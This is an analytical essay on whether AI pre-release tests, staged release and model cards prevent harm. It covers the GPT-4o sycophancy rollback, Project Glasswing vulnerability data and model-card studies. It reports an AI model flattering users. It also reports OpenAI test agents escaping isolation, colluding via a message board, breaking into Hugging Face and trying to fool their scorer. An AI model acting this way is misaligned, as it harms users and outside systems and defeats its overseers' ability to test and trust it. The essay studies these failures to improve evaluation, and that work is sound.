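On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

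OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on most of the company's automated tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they had little bearing on whether the model was too agreeable with ordinary users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had research under way on related problems.

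Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though their concern was with its tone and style and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

A test for sycophancy would very probably have caught the problem, because users found it within two days. Running the A/B test for longer might not have helped, because people tend to like flattery, and a test based on whether users like the replies can favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI suspects something similar happened in training, where the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. The A/B test may have measured approval accurately, but OpenAI was using approval as a proxy for good behaviour.

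Replaying real conversations might also have caught the problem with GPT-4o, if someone had thought to count flattery or the audit had flagged it as new. The GPT-5.4 results suggest some caution, because the real rate of encouraging emotional reliance, the closest of the 20 behaviours to the GPT-4o problem, was three times the forecast. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, and dependence on a chatbot may build up over many.

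### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Agents here are copies of a model that use software tools to work through long tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

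The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company had switched off its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents went on to compromise a company's live systems, so the ability the test measured was real. But ExploitGym did not measure whether agents would attack systems outside their task, and OpenAI built a test for that only afterwards. In early results, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is reassuring about the public product, but the harm occurred in a setting without those protections.

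OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

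The models had already found a way to produce the data that counts as proof of success without exploiting the intended flaw. They did not use it because they expected the scorer to check how they got the data. METR understands that there was no such check, so the cheat would have worked. A high score on this test could therefore have overstated the models' skill at the intended task.

These agents plainly detected that they were in a test, and they behaved worse because of it. Most discussion of evaluation awareness concerns models that behave better when they detect a test. These agents were trying to pass, and they treated breaking into another company as a way to do it.

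Two checks could have given earlier warning. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Checking which tasks were solvable would have removed much of the pressure to cheat. OpenAI's later review of training records also found that the research model probed systems outside its tasks more as training went on, so routinely measuring this behaviour might have exposed the problem before the evaluation began.

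OpenAI also had direct warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The break-in took place between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

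In this case, OpenAI responded to the warning signs as if they predicted the harm less well than they did. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company expanded the system after learning what to look for. A fairer test would use incidents the system's designers had not seen and report how many false alarms the system raised.

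METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the period from July 7 to 13, and had to leave much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions they did not examine, in a summary with the same title. OpenAI's own report is the main source on how well the safeguards worked and on the missed warnings.

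### Why incidents give no failure rate

These two cases show that serious failures can get past a developer's tests, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate requires counting both the failures and the occasions on which one could have occurred. Incident reports cover only some of the failures and usually don't include any count of those occasions.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its report. If the withdrawn update was one of them, and the other four were sound, the observed failure rate is one in five. With so few releases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had faults that nobody noticed, since users would find a subtle bias in medical advice harder to spot than flattery. The count also leaves out any updates that OpenAI's tests stopped before release, which are the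 cases where testing worked.

METR says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face incident. Dividing 700 by that number would not give the chance that an agent attacks a company. The agents recruited one another, so their decisions weren't independent, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete. The same models could have a far lower rate in ordinary use, or in a test without a message board.

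Better incident records would help show whether tests before release predict behaviour afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. To calculate an incident rate from such a log, companies would also have to record how many runs they monitored, under what conditions, and how likely their monitoring was to detect a failure.

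## What staged release has changed

OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users before launching it, and went ahead because those users liked it. A small initial release helps only if the developer notices problems and acts on them. Staged release is also meant to give people outside the company time to prepare, which reduces harm only if they use the time well and the danger is real enough for preparation to matter.

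### GPT-2 in 2019

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts on social media.

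OpenAI's researchers checked for misuse between releases by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage of the first release, but it had declined by mid-May. They found few explicit plans and no sign of anyone writing code to carry them out. OpenAI also let four research organisations study the model's potential for misuse, and published samples of its output so that others could train software to recognise it. By November OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse" and released the full model.

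This finding does little to show whether the delay succeeded or was unnecessary. It could have resulted because would-be misusers had only the weaker versions while everyone else prepared, or because few people wanted to misuse GPT-2 or it wrote too badly to be worth the trouble. The monitoring also couldn't show what people would have done with the largest version, which they didn't yet have, and OpenAI acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, were hard to observe.

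Some evidence suggests the delay was unnecessary. Students who had replicated GPT-2 published a similar model before OpenAI finished its release, and OpenAI concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* describes the alarm over GPT-2 as a wave that "came and went". But if little harm followed the full release, that could also be because the delay gave people enough time to prepare.

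The replication shows that a developer doesn't fully control how long a delay lasts. Leaks can also shorten a delay, as when the weights of one image model leaked 12 days after its limited release.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software and open-source code for flaws. It withheld the model from everyone else because, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such a model. Within about a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

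Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if someone fixes it and an attacker would otherwise have used it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers the best evidence so far on these two conditions. Software flaws suit this kind of study because they leave a more detailed public record than most other dangers from AI. A disclosed flaw normally gets an identifier with a date, the name of the affected firm and a severity rating, and separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers have used.

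Mosk compared 267 Chinese firms with 13 firms that had access to the model, from six months before the launch to six months after. The 13 were the launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, plus IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic's terms bar companies based in or controlled from China, so the Chinese firms could not join at any point.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose firms with the model disclosed 20 flaws per month before the launch and 50 per month afterwards, a 2.5-fold rise. Some of that rise might have happened anyway. If firms without the model went from four per month to five, a 1.25-fold rise, we would divide 2.5 by 1.25 and estimate that access doubled disclosures. Researchers usually do this by subtracting logarithms, so the estimate is a difference between two differences and the method is called difference-in-differences.

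The calculation assumes that, without the model, disclosures would have grown in the same proportion in both groups. Researchers cannot observe whether that is true, but they can check whether disclosures in the two groups grew at the same rate beforehand.

Mosk's version is the regression

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Accessᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Nᵢₜ is the number of flaws disclosed for firm i in month t. The term αᵢ allows each firm its own usual level, δₜ absorbs changes that affect every firm in a month, and εᵢₜ is whatever remains. Access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect. Mosk adds 1 to N because many Chinese firms disclose nothing in a typical month and zero has no logarithm.

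### What changed at the firms with access

The estimate of β is 0.784, which means disclosures rose about 2.2-fold relative to the Chinese firms. The uncertainty is considerable because the access group has only 13 firms, and a method suited to such small groups gives a range from 1.4-fold to 3.4-fold. A different regression that doesn't need the added 1 gives a rise of about 3.1-fold. Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, but only up to May 2026, because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

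| Outcome at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Up about 150% | Not reported |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
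| Number exploited within three months | Not reported | No significant change |

The 40% and 120% figures conflict less than they appear to. The 40% covers only the first two months. The comparison with Chinese firms also showed smaller effects in those months, of roughly 30% and 70%. Most of the growth came later and at a few companies. In the raw counts, Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the increase from before the launch to the summer.

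High-impact flaws rose by a larger percentage than flaws overall, and those that an attacker could use over the internet without a password or the victim's help roughly doubled.

Repairs did not slow down measurably. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and publishes the details once a fix is out. For these flaws, Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the firms with access. But the record includes only fixed flaws, so it would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

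Outside researchers, many of whom earn bounties for reporting flaws, shifted some of their work to other firms' code. Researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. If the programme caused this shift, firms without access benefited too. However, these researchers' reports to the 13 firms were already declining during 2025, and the drop is small, about one fewer flaw every two years for each researcher who had mostly worked on that code.

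### Whether attacks fell

The figures on exploitation come closest to measuring harm. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. However, this share can fall without any attacks being prevented. For example, if attackers use 6.5 of every 340 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.9%. If the firms then disclose another 230 flaws that no attacker uses, the share falls to 1.1%, even though attackers exploit as many flaws as before.

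Mosk thinks this is roughly what happened. The 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. So there is no good evidence yet that attacks fell, and no sign that the extra disclosures led to a surge.

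A real reduction may take longer to appear. If the model lets firms find flaws before attackers do, there should eventually be fewer zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when they become public. But attackers had largely developed the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch, and the 13 firms have only about four a month, so even a substantial fall would be hard to detect in half a year. The number of exploited flaws is also only a rough measure of harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single person and another against a million computers.

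### Testing the comparison

Chinese firms are a convenient control group because they never got the model, but they differ from the American firms in several ways. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm in the study disclosed 0.6 flaws a month, compared with 29 for a firm with access, and two router makers account for over 40% of the Chinese firms' disclosures. Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the model look more effective than it was.

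Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. A placebo test that dated the launch a year earlier found no effect, as it should. The check for similar trends just before the real launch is weaker, because one monthly estimate was −0.48, which could be due to chance but is large relative to the main effect of 0.784. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, is a very weak test because the nine in the sample disclosed only ten flaws in total.

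The large non-Chinese firms are more similar to the 13, but some of them also had access to the model. Anthropic gave early access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name at launch. Mosk's comparison group includes Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which Anthropic named as a partner in May, reporting that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs. Counting firms that had access as firms that didn't makes the estimated effect too small.

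Cloudflare's case also shows why disclosures are an imperfect measure of security. According to Mosk's data, none of its flaws appeared in the public record in April or May. Companies can fix problems in their own systems without announcing them, so a firm might become much safer with no rise in disclosures. A firm might also start publishing flaws it would once have fixed quietly. The typical delay between reserving a flaw's identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22 at the firms with access, so they were probably not just clearing out old reports. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, and removing hundreds may matter little if there are hundreds of thousands.

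Other model releases around the same time are a more serious problem for the study. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a less capable public model, in February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after Glasswing began. Chinese firms could not use either model. When Mosk allows for a separate effect of Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to about 63%, though it changes much less in the regression that doesn't add 1. Mosk did not make a similar adjustment for GPT-5.5.

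The record of who found the flaws also suggests that the model was not the only cause. The firms' own teams, who had access to the model, account for about a third of the raw increase. People and organisations outside each firm, many of them newcomers, account for about two fifths, and the record doesn't identify who found the rest. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other partners, but most would have had only public models. Early access probably helped the firms find more flaws, but "more than doubled" is better read as the combined effect of that access and other advantages that Chinese firms lacked.

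### Giving defenders the model and withholding it from others

Under Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders and kept it from everyone else. Mosk's comparison concerns only the decision to give defenders access. Attackers lacked the model whether they targeted Microsoft or Huawei, so comparing the two groups of firms can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone, including attackers, in April.

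Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and software developers thought a general release would make everyone safer, because every defender could then find and patch flaws. Small companies outside the programme would have gained from that, but so would criminals. Whether a general release would have helped defenders or criminals more depends on how quickly each could put the model to use.

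The public launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that a general release of Mythos Preview would not have caused immediate disaster. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But OpenAI restricted risky cyber uses in the public version, and the two models were not equal on every test. Mosk reports that on one benchmark for writing working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

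A developer could measure the benefit of early access more reliably by admitting willing organisations in random order, but it would still have no control group for measuring the effect of withholding a model from everyone.

### The repair backlog

Early access helps only if people fix the flaws the model finds before attackers find them too. The large companies with access seem to have coped with the flaws they disclosed. Open-source software, which many of those companies also rely on, as does everyone else, has fared much worse because volunteers maintain a lot of it.

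By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public.

Later counts suggest otherwise. The security company VulnCheck tracks the public ledger where Anthropic records the progress of its findings. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

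These figures probably overstate the failure. Many findings had not reached the maintainers, and Anthropic had earlier warned that it could miss fixes made without a public notice. The ledger also covers only part of the programme's work, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws. Still, 15 recorded fixes in two months is very few, and missing notices are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

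Not every finding needs a fix, either. Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. Checking false reports leaves maintainers less time for real ones.

Unrepaired flaws may soon become public faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten this to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). This pressures companies to repair flaws quickly, but it may be hard on volunteers who already can't keep up.

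### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The first may have arrived sooner, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Glasswing began. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that this model, too, could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards.

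Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent measurements are useful here. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put an earlier version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would make it about as capable as the best closed models of early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview. It may therefore not fully match Mythos Preview, but it can still threaten software whose flaws nobody has fixed.

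Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that a published patch can help attackers find the flaw it fixes, which exposes anyone who hasn't installed it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this by giving GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published in the code of its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tried, for about $1,000 each and within 48 hours. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

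The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, much of it on preparing the tests. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. On the most recent Firefox versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Even so, each patch gives attackers a hint about the flaw it fixes, so a programme that produces thousands of patches helps defenders only if the patches reach users quickly.

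Z.ai also staged its release, giving selected security partners access first and delaying the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so Z.ai's delay left time for little more than one round of repairs.

### Who gets protection

A limited release protects the organisations that the developer selects. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that starting with the largest software makers was sensible, because language models work best on widely used code similar to their training data. Repairing Windows or a major browser also protects far more people than repairing a program with a few hundred users. But the owner of unusual software, such as a small factory's control system, benefits less from both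 the model and the release programme.

Anthropic's June expansion addressed part of this by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It still excluded China and Russia, an exclusion Mosk compares to an export control imposed by a private company. Chinese routers and phones are used around the world, so leaving their flaws unrepaired also endangers people in countries Anthropic serves.

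By October 2026, limited early access had become a more permanent system. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use models with fewer safeguards. The combined programme has three tiers of access. OpenAI likewise requires organisations to register before using its models most capable of writing attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), one specialised OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has begun to distribute fixes.

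Tiers let a developer loosen safeguards for vetted users without loosening them for everyone, but the public tier still needs a filter that can tell defenders from attackers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than before in early tests, and that the company considered its safeguards just as strong. If the company is right, many more legitimate users are getting help at no extra risk. The drop in blocked requests doesn't show that the safeguards are as strong, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

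The effects of the tiers will be harder to measure than those of Glasswing. Mosk could study Glasswing because a known group of firms gained access on a known date. As more organisations join at different times and under different conditions, and as similar models become available to anyone, fewer firms will be left as a control group.

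## What model cards have changed

Project Glasswing let researchers compare firms that had the model with firms that didn't. Studies of model cards rarely have a comparison like that, and most only count what the cards contain. These counts can show whether developers write cards and fill them in, but they can't test the claims that readers understand and use the cards and that this use prevents harm.

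### What developers write

When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, developers mostly compared models by their overall performance on a test set. An overall figure can hide that a model works badly for some people. Bhat, who led a later study of how developers use model cards, summarises the proposal as nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on intended use should also name uses to avoid.

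Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, checked how far developers had followed this format on Hugging Face by October 2022. Of the platform's 74,970 models, only 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card included.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
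|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they trained the model, but few explained how well it worked or where it might fail, which a cautious user would most want to know. Model-building tools apparently generated about 85% of the few environmental impact sections automatically.

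Cards have since become much more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found one for 67% of Hugging Face models, with a median length of 238 words. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found one for 993 of the top 1,000 models. Popular models now almost always have a card, but these counts don't measure whether developers have started to fill in the limitations section.

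Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read fewer documents more closely in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They checked 102 model cards, and 30 model descriptions that didn't use the model card format, against 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 32% of the 132 documents listed uses to avoid, and 35% discussed ethics, even counting brief mentions. In one card that counted, the company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias and other ethical risks by leaving out demographic data.

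Labelling a model's description a "Model Card" evidently does little to change what people write in it. Hugging Face displays every description under that label, yet on average its descriptions covered about as much as those that did not use the format. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, covered more.

Many model cards link to a longer report, so information missing from a card may still be public. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of models that write code, found that reading the cards alone missed 19 of 40 changes in disclosure between releases. For example, the technical reports for OLMo 1 and 2 give evidence on emissions, but those for OLMo 3 and 3.1 don't. None of the four models' cards gives any such evidence, so someone who read only the cards would have missed this decline.

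### What frontier system cards leave out

Frontier developers now publish much longer model cards. OpenAI's grew from one page for GPT-3 in 2020 to 60 pages for GPT-5 in 2025, according to McMaster University (2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside evaluators appear in several companies' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators whose tests they cite.

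Readers have to take the result of an internal test on trust unless the model card describes the test well enough for them to check it. This is so even though internal tests can be accurate and developers usually have better access to their models than outsiders do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, covering what an outsider would need to understand, scrutinise and repeat the tests.

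*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied these criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one test of laboratory protocols, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19.

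All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. They gave no example questions and no full account of how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and they didn't specify what results would have led the company to a different conclusion. The lack of detail on how testers brought out the model's abilities is the most serious gap, because readers need it to interpret a low score. Under STREAM, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so all three fell short, even though they were among the most detailed of their time. They date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports are becoming more detailed.

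The best source for more recent grades is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Its panel gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The grades cover both the companies' testing and what they publish about it. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure.

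A high score for completeness doesn't show that a developer's tests are good. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to grade the documentation of 50 models. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Seven months later, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment. Both judgements could be right, because a developer can write something under every heading even if its tests are weak. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) uses the term "safetywashing" for the risk that developers will treat complete documentation as evidence of good evaluation.

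It is also unclear whether disclosure is improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. But the index had changed its indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The added companies can't explain that drop, but the new indicators might explain part of it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) gives better evidence of a decline in reporting on social impacts, because it compared successive releases from the same developers. It found that they reported less over time, particularly on bias, emissions and other environmental impacts.

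Documentation is even thinner for AI agents, which may behave differently from the models they run on. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that researchers identified as having "frontier levels" of autonomy.

### Whether prompts change what developers write

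Bhat and colleagues also tested whether a tool called DocML could help developers write better model cards. They recruited 16 people who had built and shared models, and randomly assigned half of them to use it. DocML displays the sections of a model card beside the developer's code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples and warns about empty sections. Everyone received an incomplete card and had about 40 minutes to work on two models and update the documentation.

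Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input. None of the eight without it did, although the researchers had told them about the model card format too. If the tool made no difference, a gap of three to none in its favour would occur by chance about one time in ten. So the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the evidence from Hugging Face that telling people about the format isn't enough.

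The tool didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in the card that contradicted the code. The group with the tool fixed nine of a possible 24, and the group without it fixed ten. Most of the errors remained in both groups, and counting completed sections would not have revealed them.

### Whether readers use the cards

Researchers have studied the readers of model cards less than the writers. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant compared the standard card to a summary of an academic paper, and another wondered how many people would read all of it at work. A shorter format may help, since participants in *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) rated a card as more usable than a full report. That doesn't show that they would make better decisions with it.

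Liang and colleagues changed the cards of real models to see how users would respond. They selected 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All 42 were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

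The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a comparison group, they randomly chose 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged. They divided each model's downloads by its earlier average so that a few very popular models wouldn't dominate the result. They compared the two groups using difference-in-differences, as Mosk did for Project Glasswing.

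| Batch | Models given new cards | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| First (26 models) | Up 2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | Up 2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Second (16 models) | Up 29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The 29% rise comes from 16 of the 42 models. The other 26 did no better than the comparison group. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by an average of about 12%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. They also point to the small sample, which seems a better explanation. With only 16 models, one or two that became popular for unrelated reasons could have raised the average considerably. The paper also doesn't report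 choosing the 42 models at random from those that qualified, so they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covered 66,909 models and found that the most popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. But popularity could have led to the fuller cards, because developers have more reason to document a model that many people already use.

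Even a reliable rise in downloads would be evidence of adoption rather than safety. A download shows that a person or program fetched the model, but not that anyone read the card or used the model appropriately. A good card might even reduce downloads, for instance if a hospital rejects a diagnostic model after learning that nobody had tested it on patients like its own. A better card could also increase harm by attracting more users to a flawed model.

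### Whether cards prevent harm

None of these studies links model cards to fewer misuses or failures. Liang and colleagues called for larger randomised trials that would also examine downstream effects, but the later studies have mostly measured disclosure, usability or popularity.

Cards could still prevent some honest mistakes. In the hospital example, someone would have to read the warning, understand it and have a better option, all of which is plausible. Cards seem much less likely to prevent deliberate misuse, since a list of uses to avoid is unlikely to deter an attacker. The most severe risks that frontier developers test for, such as help with biological weapons, mostly involve attackers.

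### Cards as material for outside experts

A better defence of frontier system cards is that they mainly help outside experts. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing evaluations lets a wider range of specialists examine a company's methods and suggest improvements. If so, it may not matter that most customers never open the card.

OpenAI reported in its model card for o3 that o3 and the earlier o1 had both scored 59% on a SecureBio test about troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested that o3 was no better at this than o1. But the card also stated that OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio's recommended version, published after the card, requires the model to identify every correct answer and is considerably harder. When SecureBio gave both models that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

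The easier version had probably reached the limit of what it could measure, which hid an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. Because OpenAI had stated the format in its model card, Reed and colleagues could identify it as the likely reason for the discrepancy. But finding the flaw also required an organisation that had the harder test and could run it on both models.

Outsiders can also supply context that a card lacks. Google DeepMind's report for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version, but it still makes the results look more serious than they did in the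 report.

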